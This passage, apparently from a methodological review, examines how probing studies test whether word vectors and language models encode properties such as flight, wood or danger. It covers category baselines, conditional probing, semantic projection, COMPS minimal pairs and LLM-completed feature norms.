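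Positive selectivity doesn't prove that a classifier has learned the property either. For "used in cooking", splitting the Google News vectors into two clusters scored 0.88, above the average control score of 0.82. A classifier could probably achieve positive selectivity on this list by learning the same broad division. With the Wikipedia vectors, the clusters for "wings" scored 0.85, compared with an average control score of 0.76.

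The pattern extends to other properties. With the Google News vectors, all eight properties with positive selectivity have positives that are more similar to each other than to the negatives, by at least 0.05 on average. The difference is smaller for nine other properties, and none of them has positive selectivity. So selectivity largely separates the lists that follow categories from those that cut across them. Wood and yellow are exceptions with the Wikipedia vectors, because their selectivity is positive even though the difference is close to zero. These two results are harder to explain by category than the result for cooking.

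The control sets also don't control for word frequency, which Sommerauer had identified as a possible clue to the labels for "square", "used in cooking" and "lay eggs". All three have positive selectivity throughout, but a chain of similar words may not reproduce a difference in frequency, so subtracting the control score may not remove its effect. *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which uses probes to detect WordNet categories in a language model, controls for frequency by replacing each category with random tokens of similar frequency, length and type.

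A control set may also repeat the real task. If a chain starts at *strawberry* on a list of red fruits and green vegetables, it will collect mostly red fruits, and the control labels will be nearly the same as the real ones. Sommerauer found that on average 70 per cent of the words in a chain came from one original class, either the positives or the negatives. This is only slightly more than in a random draw, which would take about 66 per cent of its words from the larger class on average, because most lists have classes of unequal size.

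The overlap is a bigger problem for cooking, where it is 81 per cent compared with 65 per cent for a random draw, and for "dangerous", where it is 69 per cent compared with 56. A classifier that had learned either property could also use it on the control task. That would raise the control score, making negative selectivity less informative and positive selectivity somewhat more convincing.

Overlap in the gender sets was higher still, at 82 per cent, although their class sizes are the same. Chains that start with a woman tend to continue with women, so much of the general similarity among these words already follows gender. One reason is that the words all name people, which leaves gender as one of the main differences between them. Writers also often mark gender with words such as "herself", while no comparable words mark wooden things. The gender sets show that a classifier can learn a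 strong signal from a small, unbalanced list, but they don't show that it could learn a weak one.

### Rabbit and duck

Selectivity summarises a list in one number. Sommerauer and colleagues also looked at the individual test words that a classifier relying on similarity is most likely to get wrong. For each test word, they found the training word with the closest vector and checked whether the two had the same label. When the labels differ, copying the neighbour's label gives the wrong answer.

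In the Wikipedia vectors, the training word closest to *duck* is *rabbit*, an animal that can't fly. The classifier rejected *duck*, but one that had learned to detect flight should have accepted it despite its similarity to *rabbit*.

The thesis gives the counts for each property separately. The totals below sum them over all the lists, so a word on several lists counts more than once. The last two columns follow from the same counts, because a rule that copies the label of the nearest training word gets every same-label case right and every opposite-label case wrong.

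| Vectors and lists | Correct, opposite-label neighbour | Correct, same-label neighbour | Accuracy of copying the neighbour | Accuracy of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, properties | 132 of 267 (49%) | 641 of 716 (90%) | 73% | 79% |
| Gigaword, properties | 108 of 270 (40%) | 647 of 725 (89%) | 73% | 76% |
| Wikipedia, gender | 174 of 216 (81%) | 697 of 716 (97%) | 77% | 93% |

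On the property lists, the classifiers beat the copying rule by only 6 points with Wikipedia and 3 with Gigaword, compared with 17 points on the gender sets. Words with an opposite-label neighbour are hard cases by selection, since their vectors resemble the wrong class. The gender results show that a classifier can still get most of them right when the signal is strong.

An accuracy of 49 per cent does not show that the classifiers often resisted the misleading neighbour, because a rule that ignores the vectors also gets many of these words right. Sommerauer prints all the opposite-label pairs for six properties: fly, dangerous, lay eggs, made of wood, swim and wheels. With the Wikipedia vectors, always giving the more common label on each list would get 25 of the 55 words right, and the classifiers got 30. With Gigaword, the same rule would get 23 of 54, and the classifiers got 19.

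### The pairs behind the counts

For "fly", twelve test words had an opposite-label neighbour in the Wikipedia vectors, and the classifier got five of them right. It accepted *quail* and *puffin* and rejected *van*, *watchdog* and *barnacle*. All seven mistakes were things that fly:

| Test word, wrongly rejected | Nearest training word |
|---|---|
| duck | rabbit |
| pheasant | deer |
| jet, twinjet, bomber | interceptor |
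| toy, machine | rabbit, tractor |

Several of these mistakes are poor evidence about the vectors. An interceptor is usually a fighter aircraft, but the dataset lists it as a thing that doesn't fly. Training on this doubtful label may have led the classifier to reject the three other aircraft. *Toy* and *machine* are odd examples of flying things, as Sommerauer acknowledges. That leaves *duck* and *pheasant* as clear failures, and *puffin*, whose nearest training word was *penguin*, as a clear success. The classifier also correctly rejected *van*, whose nearest training word was the bird *loon*, but it could do so without any information about flight.

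The pairs for wood are more revealing. The classifier accepted every non-wooden thing whose nearest neighbour was wooden, in all three such cases with the Wikipedia vectors and all six with Gigaword. With Wikipedia, these included *pen*, which was closest to *pencil*. With Gigaword, they included *pen* again, *screw* (closest to *dowel*) and *trowel* (closest to *broom*). Wooden things make up 70 per cent of this list, so the classifier may have tended to accept words regardless of their neighbours. But with Gigaword it also rejected *guitar*, whose nearest training word was *saxophone*. We would expect these results from a classifier that had learned what kinds of things are often wooden and had little information about material. They also weaken the one positive result for wood, the selectivity with the Wikipedia vectors.

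For the property "black", the classifiers got 4 of 13 opposite-label words right with Wikipedia and 4 of 15 with Gigaword. On the gender set of the same size and balance, they got 9 of 11 right.

A classifier can also use categories to score well on words whose nearest training word has the opposite label, because the two words may belong to different categories. For "lay eggs" with the Wikipedia vectors, the classifier got six of seven such words right, including *albatross*, closest to *whale*, and *giraffe*, closest to *crocodile*. A classifier that can tell birds and reptiles from mammals would get both right without learning separately which animals lay eggs. The classifier also correctly labelled *guppy* as a swimmer, which requires only the category "fish", although its neighbour *roach* was labelled a non-swimmer. Presumably the crowd had cockroaches in mind, while the vector reflects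 the freshwater fish.

### How far the neighbour test can go

Accuracy for each property is based on very few words. For "fly", five of twelve answers are correct, which is compatible with a true rate of about 20 to 70 per cent. Results also vary by corpus: "square" has three of three correct with Wikipedia but one of five with Gigaword, and "juicy" has 13 of 20 with one corpus and 2 of 13 with the other. The contrast with gender is large enough to remain when the results are pooled, but rankings of individual properties are not reliable.

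The neighbour test partly agrees with selectivity. With the Wikipedia vectors, the classifiers got 66 per cent of opposite-label words right for properties with positive selectivity and 40 per cent for the others. These figures leave "fly" out of the first group, as the thesis's table of neighbour results does, but the thesis's list of selectivity results includes "fly" among the properties with positive selectivity. Including it lowers the 66 per cent to 63. With Gigaword, the figures are 49 and 36 per cent, but the 49 drops to 28 without three properties (cooking, lay eggs and sweet).

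Agreeing with the nearest neighbour is not in itself a fault in a classifier. Cohen, Giryes and Sapiro (2018), in *DNN or k-NN*, compared neural networks with nearest-neighbour classifiers, which they treat as ideal memorisers. They found that networks behaved like nearest-neighbour classifiers on new data only when they did not overfit, and they took this as a sign of generalisation. A classifier that had learned a property perfectly would also agree with a test word's nearest neighbour whenever the two words have the same label. This is true of nearly three quarters of the test words here, and those words can't show whether a classifier has learned the property or copied the label of a similar word.

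Sommerauer concludes from the errors that the classifiers probably learned fine-grained categories instead of isolated properties, but says a larger and more systematic analysis is needed to confirm this. The pairs for wood fit that explanation well. The pairs for "fly" are less clear, because some of the labels are doubtful and the nearest neighbour is often a different kind of thing. A test with pairs chosen for the purpose, such as *pencil* and *pen*, would avoid both problems. *CG-Probes* (2026) uses a version of this test on questions from patients, comparing pairs on the same topic that differ only in the grade the probe should detect. For one kind of grade, changing the grade moved the probe's output 3.7 times as much as a paraphrase did, and for another, 6.2 times as much.

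## Methods that hold the category fixed

Selectivity compares a score with what general similarity can achieve, but a list that follows category boundaries, such as "used in cooking", can still have high selectivity. A more direct approach is to name the categories and design the test so that knowing them doesn't help. The experimenter can report the score that category alone would get, give the classifier the category, keep whole categories out of training, or compare only things in the same category.

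### A category-only score beside every result

The simplest safeguard is to assign every word to a category before seeing any results, preferably using an outside source such as WordNet, and to count the positives and negatives in each category. None of the property studies discussed so far reports the baseline these counts give. The example below uses the real totals for "has wheels" in the 2018 list, 79 positives and 349 negatives, but the division into categories is invented.

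| Category | Has wheels | No wheels | Share with wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicles | 70 | 30 | 0.70 |
| household equipment | 9 | 19 | 0.32 |
| animals | 0 | 140 | 0 |
| food | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| plants | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Answering "yes" for vehicles and "no" for everything else gives the best accuracy, 389 of 428 words, or 0.91.

Maximizing F1 requires a different rule, because a "yes" can raise F1 even where most answers are "no". Answering "yes" for another category raises F1 exactly when the share of positives in that category is more than half the current F1. One starts with the category that has the highest share and adds others in descending order until the next one has too low a share. Vehicles alone give an F1 of 140/179, or 0.78. Household equipment has a share of 0.32, which is less than half of that (0.39), so adding it would lower F1 to 0.76.

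Sommerauer and Fokkens report an F1 of 0.96 for logistic regression on the real list, which means about six mistakes. They say the list includes a large group of vehicles without wheels. A classifier that had learned only "vehicle" would misclassify all of them, so if there are more than about six, the classifier must have learned something else as well. This makes the result for wheels more convincing than the one for wood, where many negatives were animals and food.

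Finer categories weaken the conclusion again. If the vehicles could be split perfectly into types with wheels, such as cars, and types without, such as boats, the category rule would miss only the nine wheeled household items and have an F1 of 0.94, close to the classifier's. Reporting the baseline for both broad and narrow categories is therefore worthwhile. A classifier that beats only the broad baseline can distinguish cars from boats, but may have learned nothing more.

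A classifier can score below the baseline even when the vectors contain the property. The classifier has to learn the categories from a few hundred examples, while the baseline is given them, so the classifier can lose more by getting categories wrong than it gains from the property.

### Giving the classifier the category

Conditional probing removes that disadvantage. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) train two probes. One receives baseline information B and the representation, and the other receives B and a row of zeros. The difference between their scores measures what the representation adds to B.

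They define this quantity for a chosen family of probes V, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty that remains about a label Y after the best probe in the family has seen R is

H_V(Y|R) = the lowest average of −log p(correct label) that any probe in V can reach

and the usable information in a representation X beyond the baseline is

I_V(X → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, X)

The restriction to a family matters because ordinary mutual information puts no limit on how a label is computed from a vector. Every word in a property test has its own vector, so a lookup table could return the correct label for every word, and the mutual information would be at its maximum even if the vectors were random. A linear probe tested on new words can't use a lookup table.

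For a property test, B would be the category label, written as a row of numbers with a 1 for the word's own category and 0 for the others. Logistic regression then becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + c_k))

where c_k is a separate constant for each category k. The constants take care of the fact that most vehicles have wheels and no animals do. The weights w can improve the score only by separating words within a category.

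Based on the counts in the table, uncertainty about the label is 0.69 bits per word and falls to 0.27 bits once the category is known. A probe that had learned only these five categories would add 0 bits beyond the category, and one that also identified every wheel would add the full 0.27 bits.

Subtracting the baseline's score from an ordinary probe's score can give a different answer from conditional probing. Suppose category alone provides 0.42 bits, and a linear probe extracts 0.35 bits about category and 0.05 bits about wheels from the vectors. The subtraction gives −0.02, as if the vectors were useless. Conditional probing gives 0.05, because the probe is given the category and does not have to recover it from the vectors.

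Hewitt and colleagues found a difference of this sort in ELMo, whose first layer had seemed to hold more grammatical information than its second. Their baseline was the input layer, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For broad part-of-speech tags, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Half of the gap found by subtraction had come from information already in the input layer that the second layer had partly lost.

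Hewitt and colleagues always used a set of word vectors as their baseline, never a category label, and none of the property studies discussed so far uses their method. The main difficulty in applying it to those studies would be the shortage of data. Hewitt and colleagues had a large annotated corpus, while a property list has perhaps 150 words, fewer than the 300 numbers in each vector. A probe can fit such a list perfectly and then do worse on new words than a probe given only the category, which would make the estimate negative.

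A clearly positive result on unseen words would show that the vectors contain relevant information beyond the listed categories, although that information could still be a finer category or a difference in word frequency. A result near zero would be harder to interpret. The vectors may lack the property, the list may be too short, or the property may appear in different dimensions for different categories, which a single set of weights w can't capture.

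### Keeping words and categories out of training

Another way to stop a classifier from using what it has learned about a category is to test it on a category absent from its training data. A similar idea applies to tests of word pairs, where the classifier must decide whether X is a kind of Y. "Cat, animal" is a positive pair and "cat, oak" a negative one. If 90 per cent of the pairs that end in *animal* are positive, a classifier can get 90 per cent of them right by answering "yes" whenever *animal* appears, without comparing the two words. This is called lexical memorisation. Testing on new pairs doesn't reveal it, because *animal* occurs in the training pairs too.

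The remedy is to divide the words between the training and test sets first, so that no word appears in both, and then discard every pair with one word in each set. If the words are split in half at random, about half of the pairs are lost. With 80 per cent of the words in training, about a third of the pairs are lost and only 4 per cent remain for testing.

A property test has no repeated words, but its categories play the same role as *animal* in the pairs. The equivalent remedy is to hold out each category in turn, for example by training on everything except furniture and then testing on furniture. The held-out category must contain both positives and negatives. If all the animals on a list are negatives, a classifier that rejects everything unfamiliar will get them all right.

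The closest Sommerauer and Fokkens came to such a test was their experiment with edible animals. The classifiers were trained on plain food words with no animal foods, not even *pork* or *beef*, and reached an F1 of only 0.36 for "is food". On the raw feature norms, where any kind of food could appear in training, logistic regression had scored 0.88 for "is eaten". The word lists differ, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the missing category. The test was also harsher than leaving animals out, because the training set contained animals, all labelled "not food".

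A classifier's failure on a new category does not necessarily mean that the vectors lack information about the property. Sommerauer and Fokkens themselves point out, in criticizing analogy-based tests, that vectors may capture a property differently in different categories. Texts might indicate that a table is wooden through words about varnish and antiques, and that an instrument is wooden through words about tone. A classifier trained on furniture would then learn nothing that helps with instruments, although both sets of vectors carry evidence of wood.

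One can check for this by also training and testing within a category, for instance by training on half of the furniture and testing on the other half. If a classifier succeeds there but fails on instruments, the vectors contain evidence that distinguishes wooden furniture from other furniture, but no general signal for wood that the classifier could find. That counts as encoding the property if the test is meant to show whether texts reveal what tables are made of, but not if it is meant to find a part of the vector that stands for wood wherever wood occurs.

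A classifier can also fail for a more trivial reason. If it was trained without instruments, it may put all of them on the same side of its boundary but still give the wooden ones higher probabilities than the brass ones. Its accuracy would then be poor even though it had ordered them correctly. A fairer score is the chance that a randomly chosen positive from the new category gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen negative from the same category, because a shift that affects the whole category doesn't change the order.

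### Ranking things within one category

A method called semantic projection relies on order alone and needs neither negative examples nor a trained classifier. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, used it as follows:

1. Choose three words for each end of a scale. For danger, these were *safe*, *harmless* and *calm*, and *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening*.
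2. Subtract each word vector at one end from each at the other, and average the nine differences to get a direction d.
3. Take the words of one category, such as animals, and score each vector a by its position along the line, (a · d) / |d|.
4. Compare the scores with ratings of the same words by 25 people, each using a slider from 0 to 100.

The method holds the category fixed because the average animal vector adds the same amount to every animal's score. Each animal's vector is that average plus a deviation from it, so only the deviations affect the animals' order.

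Grand and colleagues tested 52 combinations of nine categories and 17 features, mainly with GloVe vectors. They measured how well the words' positions on the line correlated with human ratings, and the share of word pairs that the line put in the same order as people did. Both measures were significantly better than chance in 32 combinations (62 per cent). The median correlation was 0.47, and the median share of pairs in the same order was 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

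All 17 combinations that included danger, gender or wealth succeeded, compared with 15 of the 35 that included other features. The table gives the correlations for three features, with a dash where there was no test.

| Category | Danger | Intelligence | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| animals | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| mythological creatures | 0.72 | – | 0.70 |
| cities | 0.71 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| professions | 0.45 | 0.47 | – |
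| sports | 0.38 | 0.61 | – |
| weather | 0.79 | – | – |
| US states | – | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| first names | – | 0.65 | – |

The results are relevant to the objection to held-out categories because a feature's line is the same for every category and doesn't depend on any of them. The danger line orders storms, cities and animals, so the vectors must represent danger in a partly similar way across very different things. The lines for intelligence and size work for some categories and fail for others, as the objection predicts.

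### What a failed or successful ranking means

When a line fails to order things by a property, the vectors may still contain information about that property. The size line ordered animals well, but the weight line had a correlation of only 0.07 with people's ratings of how heavy animals are. Large animals are generally heavy, so vectors that contain information about an animal's size must also contain a good deal about its weight. The weight line may have failed because of the words that defined it, since a word like *light* has several unrelated meanings.

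In *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, Erk and Apidianaki (2024) tried to improve lines based only on antonyms. They combined the antonyms with human ratings of four fifths of the words in a category, then tested the new line on the remaining fifth. The share of pairs in the right order rose from 0.46 to 0.78 for sports ranked by speed and from 0.48 to 0.79 for animals ranked by intelligence. This suggests that the vectors contain information that the antonym lines missed.

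The improvement is smaller than it looks, because most of the pairs consisted of a test word and a training word. If a method reproduced the training ratings but had no information about the test words and placed them all in the middle of the scale, it would still order about three quarters of these mixed pairs correctly. It would misorder only the pairs whose training word lies between the middle and the test word's true position. For a category of 50 words, its overall score would be about 0.72, which is 0.06 or 0.07 below the repaired lines in these two cases. The original antonym lines did not have this advantage, since they used no ratings.

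The size of the predictions gives firmer evidence. Across all combinations, the repaired lines had an average squared error of 0.7 with GloVe vectors, compared with about 1 for always predicting the average rating, so they captured some real differences between unseen words. Lines fitted to ratings alone were useless for predicting the ratings of unseen words. Erk and Apidianaki found that such lines could match every rating perfectly, but could do so just as well after the ratings were shuffled among the words.

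Successful results also need careful interpretation. In the same study, ranking the words by frequency got 0.58 of the pairs right on average, compared with 0.64 for the antonym lines and 0.49 for random scores. Frequency alone therefore achieves more than half of the antonym lines' advantage over random scores.

Fixing a broad category also lets the narrower categories within it vary. Grand and colleagues found one of their highest correlations, 0.79, for the wetness of animals. People treat wetness as nearly yes-or-no, and a line that separated sea creatures from land animals would order most of the pairs correctly. A line that separated predators from grazing animals could do fairly well for danger. Grand and colleagues did rule out one explanation, that a few extreme cases produced the correlations. When they removed the ten most extreme words from each of the 32 successful combinations,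 the median correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47, but people also agreed less about the words that remained.

Different scales may also overlap. Dangerous things are mostly unpleasant, so a line from safe to dangerous could succeed because it captures a general contrast between good and bad. In the GloVe vectors, the lines for different features were close to perpendicular on average, with a mean cosine of 0.10, though a few pairs could still nearly coincide. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found much more overlap in the vectors that large language models assign to words. Positions on lines such as kind to cruel correlated highly with human ratings, but the positions on all the lines together reduced to about three dimensions. Human ratings have a similar structure, so the overlap isn't necessarily an error in the vectors. But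 it makes agreement with ratings of danger weak evidence that the vectors represent danger separately. The same caution applies to *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses ten pairs of antonyms for each of 32 scales to compare the internal states of Llama and Qwen models with human ratings of 360 words.

### Agreement with the classifier studies

The results agree most clearly on danger. The 2018 classifiers beat the always-yes score for this property even on the crowd-only set, although in Sommerauer's later tests selectivity for danger was positive with only one of three sets of vectors. The correlation of 0.60 within animals suggests that the vectors contain evidence of danger and that the control task was too strict to show it. However, that correlation came from different vectors than those in the classifier studies. With word2vec, the method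 that produced the vectors in both classifier studies, the median correlation across all combinations was 0.33 instead of 0.47.

The results for size go against Lucy and Gauthier's conclusion that word vectors lack basic features of perceptual meaning. Size is visible, and the vectors order animals by it about as well as by danger. But colour and material, the perceptual properties on which classifiers did worst, were not among the 17 features. Semantic projection needs a scale with two ends, such as *black* and *white*, but *yellow* and *wooden* have no single opposite. Grand and colleagues suggest that features with several distinct values, such as colour, might need more than one dimension. A line from *metal* to *wooden* might be a start for ranking furniture, but it would have no meaningful position for a plastic chair.

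## Language models tested with wrong answers of varying similarity

Ranking things within one category removes the influence of that category, but it needs a scale with two ends. With a language model, an experimenter can instead write the property as a phrase, such as "is made of wood", and change only the thing that lacks it. To score "a zebra has striped patterns" above "a bottle has striped patterns", a model needs only rough information about zebras. It needs more if the second sentence is about a horse. The drop in accuracy from the first comparison to the second measures how much an easy negative helps.

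### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in a single respect, which in a property test is the concept. One sentence is true and the other false. A language model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, so the experimenter can compare

log p(can fly | A robin) with log p(can fly | A penguin)

and count the answer as correct if the first is higher. Guessing gets half the pairs right. Both sentences end in the same phrase, and only that phrase counts, so it doesn't matter whether *robin* is a more common word than *penguin*.

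Linguists had used such pairs to test grammar. *COMPS* (Misra, Rayz and Ettinger, 2022) applied the method to properties, partly because of a weakness in probes. In its data, the properties "is an animal", "can breathe" and "can grow" apply to exactly the same concepts. Probes for the three would therefore have identical labels and scores, even if the model encoded far more about one property than about the others. A sentence names the property, so the model's responses can differ between properties. The test also trains no classifier that could learn the categories from a biased word list, though the model itself may still rely on category.

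### Four ways to choose the wrong answer

The COMPS dataset has 49,280 pairs covering 521 concepts and 3,645 properties from the CSLB norms. In the original norms, participants had listed "can breathe" for only 6 of 152 animals, so Misra and colleagues used an extended version in which Misra and others had already filled such gaps by hand.

For each property, they took up to ten concepts that have it and matched each with four that don't. Three of the four were the most similar concepts available, by three different measures:

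| Kind of negative | Measure of similarity | Negative for *zebra*, "has striped patterns" |
|---|---|---|
| taxonomic | closeness in the WordNet hierarchy | horse |
| shared properties | properties both concepts have, divided by properties either has | deer |
| co-occurrence | cosine between GloVe vectors | giraffe |
| random | none | bat |

The study covered 22 models, the largest being GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. Accuracy was up to 25 percentage points lower with similar negatives than with random ones. GPT-J had the highest accuracy with any kind of similar negative, at 76 per cent. The weakest model got 71 per cent with random negatives, so the choice of negatives mattered about as much as the choice of model. The three measures of similarity gave much the same results.

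Misra and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, which counts a concept and property as correct only if the model ranks the true sentence higher in all four pairs. GPT-J scored highest, at 53 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for guessing. If its errors on the three similar negatives had been independent, it could have scored at most 0.76³, or 44 per cent, so its errors must have clustered on the same combinations of concept and property. We would expect this if a model either has or hasn't learned that zebras are striped, but two similarity measures may also sometimes have selected the same negative, which would make errors cluster too.

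The best strict scores were 71 per cent for taxonomic properties, 57 for functional ones and 50 for visual ones. Lucy and Gauthier had found a similar order with word vectors but could not rule out missing labels as the cause. The order persists here with repaired labels, but the comparison still favours taxonomic properties. The closest negative for "is a mammal" has to come from outside the category, as *shark* does for *walrus*, while the closest negative for a colour can be another animal of almost the same kind.

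A similar negative example isn't always in the same category as the positive one, even for other properties. One of the pairs for "can fly" sets *owl* against *squirrel*, and a model that encodes only that owls are birds would get it right. Because of such pairs, the drop in accuracy underestimates how much models rely on category. Doubtful labels bias the estimate upward, since people are more likely to disagree about whether a similar negative has the property than about whether a dissimilar one, such as a bottle, does.

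### Word association

A model may prefer "a robin can fly" because *robin* and *fly* often appear together in text, so the preference doesn't show that the model represents flight as a property of robins. Misra and colleagues tried to control for this with made-up animals, in sentences such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." Across the 22 models, average accuracy was 69 per cent on these pairs and 67 per cent on the plain sentences about the same animals. Memorised phrases such as "robins can fly" therefore can't explain the results, but *robin* and *fly* still appear together in the true version.

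The next version adds a distractor. The sentence "A dax is a penguin" follows the one that makes the wug a robin, and the model has to choose the conclusion "a wug can fly" over "a dax can fly". With either conclusion, the full text now contains *robin*, *penguin* and *fly*. Average accuracy was 47 per cent in this order and 59 per cent when the sentence about the penguin came first.

In each order, position predicts the correct answer perfectly, much as category does in a badly chosen word list. A model that always chose the most recently mentioned animal would score 0 per cent when the distractor came second and 100 per cent when it came first, for an average of 50. The 22 models averaged 53 per cent over both orders, hardly better than that. GPT-J scored 26 points below chance when the distractor came second, which is better evidence that it relied on position than that it lacked knowledge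 about birds.

Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald tested 12 models with up to 13 billion parameters on the distractor pairs (*Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, 2024). The correct animal came first in half the pairs. Without examples, the models were at chance on average. With up to six worked examples, many came close to their accuracy on the plain sentences. The researchers then reworded the task as a question, "Which one of them has a flat tail?" On this version, several models picked whichever animal was in the same position as the correct answers in the examples. Four models trained to follow instructions did better than chance on both versions, though one tended to choose the animal mentioned first.

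A made-up property removes the association more thoroughly, because no text connects it with the things being tested. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* uses questions such as whether robins are "daxable", given that birds are. The negatives are split evenly between the things outside the category that resemble it most and those that resemble it least. By one of the paper's two similarity measures, *headlight* is closer to *vehicle* (0.82) than *sled* is (0.70), so a model that relied on similarity alone would extend a property of vehicles to headlights before sleds.

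The four models answered correctly in 79 to 90 per cent of cases. The rank correlation between similarity and the probability of answering "yes" ranged from 0.26 to 0.68, depending on the model and the measure. Even a model that answered perfectly according to membership would show some correlation, because members of a category usually resemble it more than non-members do.

This experiment tests whether a model can infer from category to member, which is the very inference a property test tries to exclude.

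### Later models

The COMPS scores are out of date. Even in 2022, the largest GPT-3 model got about 91 per cent on a sample of the pairs with one made-up animal, although every GPT-3 model did worse than chance when a distractor came second.

Similar negatives remained harder for a newer model of moderate size. *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025) translated the pairs into 17 languages and tested Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters by asking it directly, comparing the probabilities of sentences, and training probes on its internal states. With all three methods, scores were high only with random negatives. For "is used for heating food", the true concept is *toaster*, the random negative is *wren*, and the similar negatives are *coffee maker*, *refrigerator* and *kettle*. Labels become less certain as negatives get closer to the true concept. A kettle, for example, heats water, and someone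 could reasonably count that as heating food.

Researchers still use COMPS in 2026. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists it among the official tests of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition for language models trained on small amounts of text. *Augustinian BabyLM* (2026) reports that giving such models initial word vectors derived from images raised accuracy by an average of 1.4 points on the plain sentences and 3.7 points on those with one made-up animal, but by less than 0.2 points when a distractor was added. Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues tracked the COMPS score of the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia during training and found that the score levelled off fairly early (*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, 2026).

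An overall COMPS score can't show whether a gain came from distinguishing zebras from horses or from bottles, so each kind of negative needs a separate score. The gap of up to 25 points was measured in older and smaller models, as none of these studies includes the strongest current ones.

### Sentences built from the 21 property lists

Sommerauer also used the 21 crowd-judged word lists to test two sizes each of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that learn by filling in blanks. In one task the model had to fill in the concept ("The … is yellow") and in the other the property ("The lemon is …"). Some words are likely in any sentence, so Sommerauer divided each word's probability by its probability when both the concept and the property were blank, and took the logarithm.

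A property passed if the average for its positive examples exceeded the average for its negative examples by a wider margin than in any of 100 random relabellings of the list. When the models had to fill in the property, 12 of the 21 properties passed with the smaller BERT model, 13 with the larger one, and 8 with each RoBERTa model. When they had to fill in the concept, no more than six properties passed with any model. Sommerauer suggests that *dragonfly* brings wings to mind more readily than the reverse.

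Random relabelling rules out chance as an explanation for a model's success, but not category bias. In the property task, "used in cooking" had the largest margin in all four models, and its list has the strongest remaining category bias. All four models failed on black, red, round and roll, which also had negative selectivity in the classifier tests. But all four passed on hot, warm and green, which had negative selectivity too, so the two tests only partly agree. Failure is also weak evidence that a model lacks the information, since both RoBERTa models failed on gender.

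For a second test, Sommerauer, Sanne Hoeken and Piek Vossen produced 106,654 sentences from eight templates. The sentences follow the style of the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a system must work out what a pronoun or a blank refers to. A typical item is "John prefers the seagull over the penguin because the … can fly." They tested the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, which had been fine-tuned (trained further) on WinoGrande, a big collection of similar puzzles.

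| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, on WinoGrande itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| RoBERTa | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an accuracy of 0.95 on gender but no more than 0.77 on any of the 21 properties. It scored 0.69 for wood, 0.61 for flying and 0.51 for swimming.

Word order had a large effect. BERT chose correctly in 80 per cent of the "prefers" sentences when the seagull came first, as above, but in only 25 per cent when the template read "prefers the penguin over the seagull". The pattern reversed with "is worse than", so BERT was evidently choosing whichever thing the sentence presented favourably. The two neutral templates, such as "John has the beer and the quesadilla, the … is cold", give a fairer estimate. On these, RoBERTa scored about 0.77 in either order and BERT about 0.69.

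The published results don't show whether similar pairs were harder. The test combines every positive example on a list with every negative one, so the pairs range from similar ones, such as *seagull* and *penguin*, to very different ones, such as *broccoli* and *tyre*. Sommerauer breaks the scores down by property, template and word order, but not by similarity.

The differences between lists give only a rough indication of whether RoBERTa relied on category. It scored 0.63 on cooking and 0.52 on laying eggs, where category is a good guide to the label, and higher on black (0.68) and wood (0.69), where category is less help. If category had driven the answers, we would expect higher scores on cooking and laying eggs.

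### Norms completed by language models

To build any test of this kind, researchers need to know which concepts lack a property. Filling the gaps in norms by hand takes a long time, so researchers have begun to use language models to do it.

Suresh and colleagues first used a model called Flan-T5 to decide whether each unlisted feature was true of each concept. A stronger model, GPT-4o, then rechecked only the "true" answers, so the negatives depend on Flan-T5 alone. They may still be fairly reliable, because Flan-T5 tended to answer "true" too often.

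The check against human judgements is less reassuring for a test with similar negatives. Suresh and colleagues measured agreement with d′, which compares how often the model accepts true pairs (H) with how often it accepts false ones (F):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The models scored above 3. A model that got 93 per cent of both true and false pairs right, for instance, would score about 3. But this check used only the random pairs on which people had been unanimous. COMPS suggests that random negatives are the easiest to reject, so the result may not hold for near misses. Suresh and colleagues wanted norms that match human judgements of similarity, not a probing dataset, and did not balance the categories.

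Using models to check labels is also risky when other models then take the test. If both models make the same mistake, the test will count it as a correct answer. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) examines this and finds the effect stated in its title, using grammatical pairs in English and Quebec French for which every individual human judgement is public. The same could happen in property tests.

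### Probes of image and text models on denser norms

*Seeing What Tastes Good* (Oneata, Elliott and Frank, 2025) used completed norms for probing. The researchers took 278 properties from McRae's norms and asked GPT-4o whether each was a common trait of each of the 1,854 concepts in THINGS, a collection of photographed objects. This took more than 515,000 queries and cost $127.64. The number of concepts labelled dangerous rose from 121 to 299, and the number labelled as laying eggs rose from 39 to 83, partly because McRae's norms covered only 541 concepts.

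Oneata and colleagues checked the labels for ten properties by counting how many of the human-listed positives GPT-4o had also accepted. It had accepted 94 to 100 per cent. The check would not reveal concepts that GPT-4o wrongly accepted, and it doesn't cover the negatives. For each property, every concept without it served as a negative, with no control for category.

Oneata and colleagues trained a logistic regression for each property on vectors from image models, text models and models trained on both. The table gives F1 minus the F1 expected from random guessing. They call this difference selectivity, but it involves no control task, so it does not remove the effect of category.

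| Property | Swin-V2 (images) | CLIP image encoder (images and captions) | Gemma (text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| has four legs | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
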